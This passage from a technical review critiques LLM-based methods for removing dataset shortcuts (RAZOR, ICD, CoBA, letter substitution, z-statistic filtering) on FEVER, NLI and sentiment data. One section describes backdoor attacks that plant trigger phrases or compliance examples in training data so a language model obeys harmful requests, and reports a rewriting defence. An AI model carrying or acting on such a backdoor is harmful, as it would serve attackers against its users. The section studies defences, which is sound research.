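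| Rewrite of C | Vector | Score | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson never played for the Lakers. | (−4, 3) | 1.14 | passes |
| Magic Johnson played only for the Giants. | (0, 5) | 0.30 | passes |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | (4, 3) | 0.02 | fails |

The claim that he played for the Lakers has the lowest score, but the evidence now supports it, so the check rejects it. RAZOR inserts the claim about the Giants. This also lowers the scores of A and B, which depend on C, and all four claims now score 0.30.

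If the version with *never* had been the only one to pass, RAZOR would have inserted it, even though it scores worse than the original. The published algorithm compares the rewrites with each other but not with the text they replace.

### Shortcuts the score misses

The feature vector records how much weight the word at each position has, but not which word it is. Suppose every refuted claim had *never* as its third word, every supported claim had *always* there, and the two words were equally common. In claims of the same length, the two words would add the same numbers to the feature vector. A classifier could predict every label from that one word, and the score would not reflect it. The formula adds all the words together before it compares anything, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as comparing the positions of the same word across labels. Negation can still affect the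 score indirectly, because "did not" lengthens a claim and moves the words that follow it.

The weights also favour rare words. The logarithm in the formula is 11.5 for a name that occurs in one claim out of 100,000, but only 3.0 for a word that occurs in one out of 20, so a common cue such as *not* counts for much less than the names around it. When RAZOR scores the claim alone, it cannot detect cues that consist of a relation between two texts, such as word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests. The score also misses a writer's style or a positive tone that shows only in the choice between equally common words.

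Balancing the labels doesn't bring the score to zero either. Suppose the refuted claims have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the supported claims have the same two. The label can't be predicted from these vectors, yet every claim scores 0.5, because it is identical to one of the claims with the opposite label and at right angles to the other. The scores would reach zero only if all four vectors pointed the same way. RAZOR's objective therefore rewards uniform text as well as balanced text, and Huang and colleagues had suspected that human edits were less useful because they lacked variety.

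The method can also remove words that carry meaning. Yang and colleagues want to equalise all surface features of words across labels, but some of those features differ for good reason. In film reviews, *terrible* is expected to appear more often under the negative label. A review containing it could score highly, and the model could replace "The acting is terrible" with "I wanted my two hours back". The new sentence is still negative and would pass the label check, but the classifier would have one fewer example from which to learn what *terrible* means. Joshi and He described this loss for neglected robust features. The danger is smaller in fact-checking, where the label should depend on the evidence and a claim's wording should not reveal it.

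### Results on FEVER

Yang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on FEVER data rewritten by GPT-3.5 or by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They tested both classifiers on ordinary FEVER claims and on a challenge set they call FEVER-Adversarial. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported spread after ±.

| Training method | FEVER, BERT | FEVER, RoBERTa | Adversarial, BERT | Adversarial, RoBERTa |
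|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 64.1 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |
| EDA | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.0 | 66.4 ± 1.5 |
| CrossAug | 90.3 ± 0.4 | 91.0 ± 0.5 | 63.6 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.4 |
| Reweighting | 87.5 ± 0.9 | 89.1 ± 1.2 | 64.5 ± 2.2 | 67.2 ± 2.0 |
| Product of experts | 86.3 ± 1.8 | 90.2 ± 1.8 | 65.2 ± 2.8 | 68.0 ± 2.5 |
| CLEVER | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 1.7 | 56.2 ± 2.5 | 62.6 ± 3.0 |
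| RAZOR with Llama 3.1 | 88.0 ± 1.2 | 90.6 ± 2.3 | 66.0 ± 2.0 | 68.8 ± 3.0 |
| RAZOR with GPT-3.5 | 88.7 ± 2.2 | 90.5 ± 2.0 | 66.7 ± 2.0 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |

EDA swaps, inserts and deletes words at random or replaces them with synonyms. Product of experts trains the classifier together with a model that has learned only the shortcut. CLEVER trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtracts the second model's output from the first's.

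RAZOR with GPT-3.5 has the highest accuracy on FEVER-Adversarial for both classifiers, but its gains over training on the original data are small. BERT gains 2.6 points, only slightly more than the spread of 2.0 in RAZOR's result, and RoBERTa gains 2.2. CrossAug does better on ordinary FEVER, but Yang and colleagues discount that result because the ordinary test set contains the same shortcuts as the training data.

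Lee and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for CrossAug, which slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary FEVER and raised it on an adversarial set from 49.7% to 51.8%. CLEVER's last place is also surprising, because it had beaten CrossAug by at least 5.85 points on unbiased claims, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). Differences in test data and training settings could explain both reversals, but the reversals still make the comparison between RAZOR and its rivals less certain.

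### What FEVER-Adversarial measures

Yang and colleagues describe the sentences in FEVER-Adversarial as free of shortcuts, but their paper does not identify the set further. Their code page links to the adversarial data from FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report that teams wrote these claims to make existing systems fail. Many claims require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Others replace words or turn a date into a calculation, such as "4 years before 2005" for 2001. The paper's breakdown of attack types does not include negation. If Yang and colleagues used this set, a higher score on it could come from better handling of unfamiliar wording, even if the negation cue is still in place.

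An experiment by Lee and colleagues makes this explanation plausible. They had GPT-2 paraphrase claims from the FEVER training data, with no attempt to remove a shortcut, and added the paraphrases to that data. BERT's accuracy on their adversarial set rose from 49.7% to 52.5%, a gain about as large as RAZOR's. Its accuracy on the Symmetric set, where the negation cue is useless, hardly changed (58.8% to 59.0%). Yang and colleagues mention the Symmetric set but report no results on it.

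Yang and colleagues measured how much the rewriting changed the wording of the training data, using BLEU, which scores the word sequences that two collections of text share. The training set's BLEU score rose from 11.0 to 22.4 against FEVER-Adversarial and fell slightly, from 13.3 to 12.0, against ordinary FEVER. They take this as a sign that RAZOR removes lexical shortcuts. But the rewritten data also resembled the adversarial test more closely, which could raise accuracy there whether or not the shortcuts were removed.

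To show that the scoring matters, and not just GPT-3.5's rewriting, Yang and colleagues replaced the feature vectors with a model's own sentence representations and left the rest of the method unchanged. This version did worse than RAZOR with both classifiers, so the choice of examples and rewrites makes a difference. But the experiment does not show that RAZOR's choice is better than a random one, because they did not also have GPT-3.5 rewrite an equal number of randomly selected claims.

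### How many negation words disappeared

RAZOR's effect on the negation cue should be easier to measure. Yang and colleagues sampled 500 original claims with their rewrites and counted the words *no* and *not*. They report the reduction as 36.2%, as about 40%, and as a factor of two. These figures do not agree, since a 36.2% drop leaves 64% of the words, which is a reduction by a factor of about 1.6.

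The count of negation words also misses other ways of negating. If the rewriter changed "did not win" to "failed to win", the count would fall by one, but in FEVER "failed to" predicts refutation slightly better than "did not" does (88% against 83%). Label-preserving rewrites can also make a cue rarer without making it a less reliable predictor of the label, as with "nobody is" in SNLI.

Yang and colleagues do not report the share of claims with *not* that are refuted before and after RAZOR's rewriting, which would settle the question. Schuster and colleagues reported that figure for their reweighting method. After reweighting, refuted claims made up 35% of the weighted occurrences of "did not", close to the third expected for a word unrelated to three equally common labels.

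In a user study, ten participants rated explanations that highlighted in colour the words in the evidence that most influenced RoBERTa's answer. Explanations from RoBERTa trained with RAZOR averaged 4.1 out of 7 for reasonableness, compared with 2.5 for the original model. But participants saw the original model's explanation for the original claim and the RAZOR-trained model's explanation for the rewritten claim, so the higher rating may reflect an easier claim, a better classifier or both.

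### Transfer between SNLI and MNLI

Yang and colleagues had no adversarial test for NLI, so they trained classifiers on one NLI dataset and tested them on the other. The gains were largest when they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent for this combination. One of the classifiers, DistilBERT, is a smaller version of BERT.

| Classifier | Original SNLI | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | Rewritten by Llama 3.1 |
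|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.2 ± 2.9 | 74.1 ± 3.2 | 74.3 ± 2.9 |
| RoBERTa | 85.4 ± 2.0 | 86.5 ± 2.2 | 85.5 ± 2.0 |
| DistilBERT | 65.6 ± 2.3 | 68.6 ± 2.2 | 66.3 ± 2.0 |

Yang and colleagues say BERT improved with GPT-3.5 by 5.63 points of accuracy and 8.14 points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but both numbers are relative percentages. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points, which is 5.63% of 70.15, and F1 rose by 5.1 points, from 62.8 to 67.9. The accuracy gain is again close to the reported spread, though in this combination every classifier improved with both rewriters.

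Accuracy also rose when the training and test data came from the same dataset, from 91.7% to 93.2% for BERT on SNLI. This is odd because a classifier that stops using shortcuts should lose accuracy on the ordinary test, as BERT did after reweighting on FEVER. The rewrites probably also helped in some other way, perhaps by varying the wording or adding examples clearer than the crowd workers' originals.

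The choice of rewriter mattered less for BERT than for the other two classifiers. With Llama 3.1 as the rewriter, BERT did as well on MNLI as with GPT-3.5, while RoBERTa gained only 0.2 points and DistilBERT 0.8. On FEVER-Adversarial, Llama's rewrites raised BERT's accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered its F1 slightly, from 69.8 to 69.6, whereas GPT-3.5's raised it to 73.8. All three classifiers are small, and the developers of ICD, a later rewriting method, have re-tested RAZOR on larger models.

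Yang and colleagues used one model both to rewrite claims and to check the labels, so switching from GPT-3.5 to Llama changed both steps at once. Their results can't show whether Llama wrote less useful claims or let through more wrong labels. A model that misreads the evidence when it writes a claim may misread it in the same way when it checks the label. Yang and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten labels.

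### Rewriting against cues planted by an attacker

An attacker can deliberately plant a cue like the negation cue that FEVER's annotators created by accident. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that pair a chosen phrase, the trigger, with harmful behaviour. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt. The trigger is a shortcut that the people training the model do not know about, so a defence that works without being told the shortcut is especially useful.

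Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, have a language model rewrite every training example before training, with instructions to remove anything harmful. For each example, the system also retrieves the three most similar texts from a collection of harmless ones and includes them in the prompt as samples of safe writing. Unlike RAZOR, the method doesn't score examples to find suspicious ones and has no label to preserve, so the rewriter can change what an example asks for.

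They prove that a rewrite is more likely to be harmless with the retrieved texts than without them. The proof treats the rewriter as a mixture of harmless and harmful writing, in proportions that depend on the prompt. Harmless texts in the prompt multiply the odds of harmless writing by a ratio that the proof assumes to be greater than one. This guarantees an improvement, but not that most rewrites will be harmless. If 10% of the rewrites were harmless without retrieval, the odds would be 1 to 9, and doubling them to 2 to 9 would raise the harmless share to only 18%.

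Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four small open models on data poisoned with five kinds of backdoor. They counted an attack as successful when the model did not refuse a harmful request that contained the trigger. The average success rate was 74.6% with no defence, 40.2% with rewriting alone and 30.7% with retrieval added. Plain paraphrasing, with no mention of safety in the prompt, reduced it to 41.0%. Paraphrasing probably works because a trigger has to recur in the same form, and rewording every example breaks up the repetition.

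Paraphrasing did not help the two Llama models when the poison had no trigger. In this attack, 2% of the training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and a paraphrase of such an example teaches the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2.1% of harmful test requests before the attack and 72.0% after it. With paraphrased data, it complied with 73.3%. Retrieval-based rewriting lowered the rate to 33.4%, still far above the rate before the attack. Rewriting a clean instruction dataset with retrieval did not lower any of the four models' average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks, so this defence did little harm to general ability.

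## ICD, which rewrites data until a biased feature predicts nothing

RAZOR's score misses any shortcut that is a relation between two texts, such as word overlap. The first step in ICD (information gain-guided causal intervention debiasing), a 2025 framework, is to name the shortcut. ICD then calculates how many examples have to change, and a language model rewrites them until the feature carries no information about the answer. ICD works on instruction-tuning data, which pairs requests with correct answers to teach a language model to follow instructions.

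### Finding the feature

ICD gets its list of features from an earlier method, which Du, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*. If a model represents two inputs almost identically but their correct answers differ, it has probably encoded something other than what decides the answer. The search has four steps:

1. Compare the model's internal vectors for pairs of examples, and keep pairs with very similar vectors but different correct answers.
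2. Drop pairs where the model gets both answers wrong, since it may not have understood either. Among the rest, keep those where it gives both examples the same answer and assigns a low probability to the correct answer it missed.
3. For each remaining pair, average the vector components that nearly agree and set the others to zero. The result should represent whatever the two examples share.
4. Reduce these vectors to two dimensions, group them into clusters, and ask GPT-4 to describe what the pairs in each cluster have in common.

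Du and colleagues put the descriptions into prompts, as warnings that a feature has nothing to do with the task. According to ICD's developers, this could suppress only two biases in Llama 2 13B, so they changed the training data instead. Their search found three features for each task:

| Task | Feature that ICD balances | Other features found |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Popularity of a person or place | Social prominence, nationality |
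| NLI | Word overlap | Similar meaning, similar topic |
| Paraphrase identification | Word overlap | Similar syntax, similar keywords |
| Sentiment | Negation words | Complex language, words such as *overcomes* or *tragic* |

Some of these features are poor candidates for removal. For example, similarity in meaning between a premise and a hypothesis is often a good reason to answer "entailment". The search finds features that mislead the model on some examples, which includes useful but incomplete clues. The search also needs a single correct answer for comparison, so it can't handle tasks such as writing an essay.

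### From zero information gain to equal counts

Information gain measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Let Y be the label and B the feature. The uncertainty before seeing the feature is the entropy H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), measured in bits. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the feature, H(Y|B), is the same quantity calculated separately for each value b and averaged, with each value weighted by how often it occurs. The gain is the difference:

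H(Y) − H(Y|B) = Σ_b P(b) Σ_y P(y|b) log₂ [P(y|b) / P(y)].

ICD's goal is to make this zero. For each b, the inner sum measures how far the labels of examples with that value differ from the labels of the whole dataset. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The total can therefore be zero only if P(y|b) = P(y) for every label and every value that occurs. If all labels are equally common, every label must then be equally common at each value of the feature:

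N(yᵢ, b) = N(yⱼ, b),

where N(y, b) is the number of examples with label y and feature value b.

Zero gain requires equal counts of each label only when the labels are equally common overall. With 600 positive and 400 negative sentences, it requires three positive sentences for every two negative ones, both among sentences with negation and among those without it. A rewrite that preserves labels could not produce equal counts in both groups, because the totals would stay at 600 and 400.

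The criterion is older than ICD. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued that no single feature in a language-understanding task should reveal anything about the label, and they applied this to every word. Even *amazing* should not predict a positive review by itself, because a reader has to see how the writer uses it. ICD adds a procedure for meeting the criterion, but for only one feature per task.

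### Making the fewest rewrites

Suppose a sentiment dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative sentences, with negation words distributed as follows:

| | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 400 |
| Negative | 300 | 200 |

The labels have an entropy of 1 bit. A quarter of the 400 sentences with negation are positive, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Two thirds of the other 600 are positive, which leaves 0.918 bits. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.918 = 0.875, so negation provides about 0.12 bits of information about the label.

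ICD decides what to rewrite with a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. The program calculates how many examples of each label to move from one feature value to another, keeping the total as small as possible while leaving each feature value with equal counts of every label. In the example, the minimum is 200 rewrites. Adding negation to 200 positive sentences, removing it from 200 negative ones, or doing 100 of each would bring the gain to zero.

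These solutions require the same number of rewrites but produce different datasets. Adding negation to 200 sentences raises its share of the data from 40% to 60%, and removing it from 200 lowers the share to 20%. Adding it to 100 and removing it from 100 keeps the share at 40%, which avoids a distribution shift. An objective that counts only rewrites scores all of these solutions equally.

Continuous features must first be divided into categories. For word overlap, ICD groups pairs into low (below 0.4), medium (0.4 to 0.6) and high (above 0.6). The rewriter then has up to three attempts to edit each chosen example, and a check confirms whether the result has the intended feature value. A script can calculate overlap or search for words on a list of negations. For popularity, the biased model itself classifies the person or place as popular or not.

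A rewriter could change the positive sentence "The plot is gripping" to "There is not a dull moment in the plot", which contains a negation but is still positive. If the rewriter overused this phrase, however, it would become a new shortcut. A formula from Gardner and colleagues shows why more data would not help. They imagine a person who collects examples with two equally likely labels. Whenever a certain word appears with the first label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws another. Among the collected examples that contain the word, the share with the second label is then 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, that share is two thirds, however many examples the person collects. A rewriter that prefers certain words for one label would have a similar effect.

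### Results for Llama and Gemma

ICD's developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of MNLI, paraphrase, sentiment, question-answering and conversation data. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning on the rewritten mixture.

| Test | Original data | Rewritten by ICD |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 84.3 | 83.8 |
| SNLI, a different NLI dataset | 71.2 | 75.2 |
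| HANS | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| PAWS | 62.2 | 65.3 |

The small loss on the ordinary test and the gains elsewhere are what one would expect from removing a shortcut. The largest gain was on SNLI, which was not designed to defeat word overlap, so some of the improvement may come from other effects of the rewriting, such as more varied wording.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests the overlap shortcut in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but describe different trips. A program produced many of the pairs by swapping words within a sentence and others by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair that came directly from either method.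 After training on ordinary question pairs from the website Quora, BERT scored over 90% on pairs of that kind but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its PAWS score to 85%.

ICD's PAWS score is less impressive when compared with answering "no" every time. The ICD paper uses the official test set of 8,000 Wikipedia pairs. In the Wikipedia part of PAWS, 44.2% of pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" would score about 56%. ICD raised Llama's score from about 6 points above that level to about 9. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, Llama with ICD still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

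One PAWS pair shows a kind of error that remains common. The first sentence describes Ann deciding that Peggy loses her visitation, and the second reverses the names. Llama called the sentences equivalent after ordinary fine-tuning but told them apart after ICD.

Gemma 2 9B also improved when the developers trained it on the data they had rewritten for Llama, so one rewritten dataset can help more than one model. They checked for damage to general ability with MMLU (academic subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and TruthfulQA (whether models repeat common misconceptions). Overall, ICD did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and its advantage was clearest on BIG-Bench Hard and TruthfulQA.

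### RAZOR on the same models

RAZOR gained much less in the same experiments. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on most of the datasets outside the training mixture, but it lowered accuracy on PAWS and on MRPC, a set of paraphrase pairs taken from news articles. It also scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on most of the general benchmarks. ICD's developers attribute these weaker results to RAZOR's assumption that shortcuts are particular words, which is consistent with the weakness in RAZOR's scoring formula.

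However, the comparison favours ICD in two ways. First, RAZOR needs a fixed set of labels to calculate its scores, so the developers applied it to the NLI, paraphrase and sentiment data and left the question-answering and conversation data unchanged. Second, HANS and PAWS both test word overlap, the feature that ICD balanced in the NLI and paraphrase data. Testing on a challenge set built around a different shortcut would show whether ICD's advantage extends beyond the feature it balanced.

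### Balanced words, unbalanced phrases

Balancing features one at a time does not balance their combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show this with four training examples:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so its information gain is zero. The two words together still determine the label, with a gain of 1 bit. A model could learn what *not* does to an adjective, or it could memorise the four phrases. If it memorised them, it would classify "not very good" as positive because the text contains "very good".

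Balancing pairs of words as well would not solve the problem. It would require examples in which "very good" is negative and "not good" is positive, and a model could not learn what those phrases mean from such data. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that if every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the data contain nothing to learn. They doubt that any intermediate level of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the meaning.

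ICD stays far from that extreme because it balances only one feature per task. The second and third features on its list keep whatever correlation they had, and a rewrite aimed at the first may strengthen that correlation. Balancing several features together soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so the dataset of 1,000 sentences above would average less than one sentence per combination.

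Schwartz and Stanovsky also object to the goal of making a feature predict nothing. Some correlations are common knowledge, such as people usually being happy to receive a gift. People rely on these correlations to fill in what a text leaves out, though the correlations sometimes mislead them. Balancing the data between happy and unhappy recipients would keep a model from learning a sensible default. This objection applies less to artifacts such as crowd workers' use of negation, which reflect how people completed a task rather than how the world is.

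### Features that the answer depends on

ICD treats every feature on its list as something that should not help predict the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the feature's associated label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The *not* in "The differential will not grow" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

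Word overlap is also necessary in many entailments. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing *doctor* with *guard* in one sentence reduces the overlap but makes the pair neutral. A rewriter that must lower the overlap and keep the label can use only synonyms or paraphrases, and a careless substitution creates label noise.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether balancing the labels makes a model's accuracy independent of such a feature. They trained RoBERTa-large only on MNLI pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did poorly, especially on entailments, although overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. The same experiment with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, produced no large difference. Entailments with low overlap often require knowledge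 of the world, for example that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place, and balancing the labels can't add that knowledge to training examples that lack it.

Balancing did not remove overlap from the model's internal representations either. A simple classifier could detect high overlap from these representations with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.5% after training on a balanced subset. When Joshi and colleagues erased the overlap information directly, accuracy on the task fell sharply. A good model can therefore still use a feature that has zero information gain in the training data.

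Their work also gives reason for caution about ICD's score on HANS. RoBERTa-large, trained on ordinary MNLI, correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's own evaluation data. The HANS sentences require a model to understand passives and words such as *probably*, which are rare in those MNLI pairs. A higher HANS score can therefore come from a better grasp of grammar as well as from less reliance on overlap.

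Popularity is the hardest feature to rewrite because a famous person's fame is tied to their achievements. If the question is who discovered radium, replacing Marie Curie with an obscure chemist makes the answer false. When the answer comes from a passage, the rewriter can keep the example consistent by changing the name in the passage, question and answer, but the example then teaches a false statement about the world unless the new name is clearly fictional. ICD's appendix describes how the biased model checks whether the new person or place is popular, but it describes no check of whether the answer is still correct. That check is also missing for overlap and negation, though a careful rewriter can usually change those features and keep the answer.

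The developers use the word *popularity* loosely in one of their examples. The passage in this test question says that a member of the Scottish Parliament can introduce a member's bill and that an outside proposer can submit a private bill. Asked who can submit private bills, the model with ordinary fine-tuning chose the member. The developers attribute this error to the member's greater popularity, but the model may have picked the first candidate mentioned.

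### CoBA's edits to several biases at once

ICD keeps the label and changes the feature, whereas *CoBA* describes a method that flips the label and tries to counter several biases in the same rewrite. The method first uses GPT-4o-mini to split a text into subject-predicate-object triples, so "I love In-N-Out" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out). It then identifies the words that most influence the predictions of each of five classifiers. It treats words that are influential for a majority of the classifiers as real evidence and the other influential words as possible shortcuts.

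The language model changes triples that contain real evidence to fit a new label, and leaves triples that contain possible shortcuts unchanged. It also swaps gendered words, shuffles the other triples, sometimes deletes them, and then writes a new text from the result. Shuffling is meant to add the variety that minimal edits lack.

The vote is less reliable for strong shortcuts, because many classifiers learn them. If all five relied on *nobody* to recognise contradictions in SNLI, the method would treat the word as real evidence and remove it from the flipped copies, where it must stay to break the correlation. The vote works better for cues that few classifiers learn, such as the name Nancy, which BERT ranked as the most important word in a positive film review and two other models did not.

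ICD reportedly raised BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDb and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. On the human-edited IMDb reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2%, compared with 86.1% for an earlier automatic method for label-flipping edits. ICD also reduced BERT's gender bias on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one and has an ideal score of 50. BERT scored 59.7 after further training on IMDb and 52.0 when that training included the rewritten reviews.

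Other results make it doubtful that removing shortcuts explains all of this. As with RAZOR on SNLI, a gain on the ordinary test, here nearly nine points on MNLI, is odd for a model that has stopped using shortcuts. In a test of robustness from IMDb to shorter film-review sentences, *CoBA* reports a score of 83.2, compared with 63.2 without added data. Plain paraphrases by a language model scored 83.0. The paper also reports an experiment in which its authors switched parts of the method on and off and trained BERT on IMDb:

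| Changes to the triples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither shuffling nor gender swaps | 94.9 |
| Gender swaps only | 92.9 |
| Shuffling only | 95.7 |
| Both | 95.4 |

Shuffling alone did better than the full method, and gender swaps alone lowered accuracy by two points. Countering another bias therefore reduced accuracy, but shuffling increased it by more.

The flipped reviews can be ambiguous. One is labeled "positive" and calls the film great, but still complains that the timeline is "screwed up" and that the evil brother has no motive. The human-edited version corrected both complaints. The CoBA paper defends the mixed version because it lies close to the boundary between the labels, where examples can be especially informative. The paper does not measure how accurately the model extracts triples or turns them back into text, so it is unknown how often the model also loses or changes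 facts.

### Replacing events with random letters

When a question's answer depends only on its logical structure, a rewriter can avoid ICD's problem with famous people by removing the people and events. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) takes this approach. For example, "Every tabby is a cat" and "Wren is a tabby" imply that Wren is a cat. Rewritten as "Every B is a K" and "Q is a B", they imply that Q is a K, and a model can't answer this version from what it knows about cats.

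GPT-4o-mini identifies the events or objects in each question and replaces them with placeholders. A script assigns random capital letters to the placeholders, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trains on the result. Test questions go through the same conversion, so they look like the training questions even if the original subjects were different. This removes much of the distribution shift.

Gui and Ji tested the method on three versions of PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems. One uses everyday facts, one rearranges those facts into statements that conflict with common sense, and one uses made-up words such as *xvua*. The table shows accuracy in percent for models that learned to write out their reasoning.

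| Training | Everyday facts | Against common sense | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original examples | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| 100 examples with letters | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| 90% of the data, original | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| 90% of the data, with letters | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

Trained on the original data, the model solved everyday problems almost perfectly, but more of that data barely helped with statements that conflict with common sense. When the data was converted to letters, the larger training set raised accuracy on those statements to 93%. Gui and Ji say that the conversion lowers accuracy on everyday facts by at most 3 points. This holds for the full training set, but with 100 examples the loss was 12 points. The model may have earned some of those 12 points before the conversion by knowing the answers rather than deducing them.

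The benefit was smaller on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. Letters raised accuracy on the questions that conflict with common sense from 68.9% to 78.0% with 100 examples, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% with 90% of the data. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had shown little difference between CLadder's everyday and implausible questions, so there was less of a shortcut to remove.

When Gui and Ji assigned letters to events in alphabetical order instead of at random, the model learned faster at first but ended up clearly worse. Alphabetical assignment makes a letter's place in the alphabet match the order in which its event first appears in the question, and the model can exploit that pattern. Random assignment removes this correlation, just as ICD's equal counts remove the one between negation and sentiment.

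The method can't be used for most of the tasks ICD covers. In NLI, "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running" because dogs are animals, and replacing both nouns with unrelated letters removes the reason for the label. A film review with its events and adjectives removed has no sentiment left to classify. Gui and Ji acknowledge that the conversion may suppress useful context, and tested it only on questions with two possible answers.

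## Editing SNLI premises so that a telltale phrase fits two labels

ICD balances one named feature per task. Three years earlier, Wu, Gardner and colleagues had tried to weaken many cues at once by generating new examples and discarding those that strengthened a correlation. In December 2025, Román Jaimes kept each SNLI hypothesis and its telltale phrase, and had a language model edit the premise until another label was correct. He also measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on ordinary data when it trains on such edits.

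### Generating examples and filtering out the cues

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. Many of the generated labels were wrong, so the researchers also trained the model to give each hypothesis a low probability under the wrong labels. They then dropped examples if a separate classifier assigned too low a probability to the label.

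They then filtered the examples with the z-statistic, which Gardner and colleagues had proposed as a test for words whose labels are too uneven to be chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were unrelated to the label, which is one third in NLI. The 1,784 cases of "nobody is" in SNLI, all contradictions, give a z of about 60. A phrase that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a z of only 2.4, because three examples can easily share a label by chance.

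The filter builds the new dataset batch by batch. It calculates z for single words, pairs of adjacent words, hypothesis length, word overlap and a hypothesis-only classifier's prediction, and rejects every example that has a feature already strongly associated with its label. At first this removed about 85% of the generated data, because GPT-2 had learned SNLI's shortcuts along with the task. Wu and colleagues then trained the generator further to avoid the features that caused rejections.

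BERT trained on standard SNLI scored 90.5% on the standard test and 80.3% on SNLI-hard, the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Training on filtered original and filtered generated examples gave scores of 88.1% and 82.8%. Training on all the originals plus filtered generated examples gave 90.7% and 81.8%. Keeping all the originals therefore preserved accuracy on the standard test but reduced the gain on SNLI-hard. On MNLI, filtering both sets raised BERT's score on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%.

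A filter can only select from the examples the generator produces, and SNLI had no entailment examples containing "nobody is" for GPT-2 to imitate. Gardner and colleagues point out that filtering could remove a word like *nobody* from the data altogether.

### Scoring phrases with LF-LMI

Román Jaimes first ranks two-word phrases with a score he calls log-frequency local mutual information, or LF-LMI. For a phrase w and a label l, it is

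LF-LMI(w, l) = ln count(w, l) × ln [P(l|w) / P(l)].

The first factor grows with the number of times the phrase occurs with the label, and the second with how much the phrase raises the label's probability. For "nobody is" and contradiction, the first factor is ln 1,784 ≈ 7.49. The phrase raises the probability of contradiction from one third to 1, so the second factor is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The product is 8.2, close to the published 8.26.

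The standard measure uses a phrase's count instead of the logarithm of the count, so it favours common phrases. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, and scores about 3,200, against 1,960 for "nobody is". Using the logarithm lowers the score for "in the" to about 2.2 and brings four more negation phrases, such as "no one", into the top 15 for contradiction.

Román Jaimes regards "in the" as noise, but its z-statistic is above 30, and Gardner and colleagues found that models respond to common words with slightly uneven labels. They trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. Its average probability of contradiction was 12.5 points higher for the 50 contradiction words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. The words with the highest z for neutral were *for* and *to*. A method that selects examples by their most predictive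 phrases does little about such words elsewhere in the data.

### From a phrase to a pair of examples

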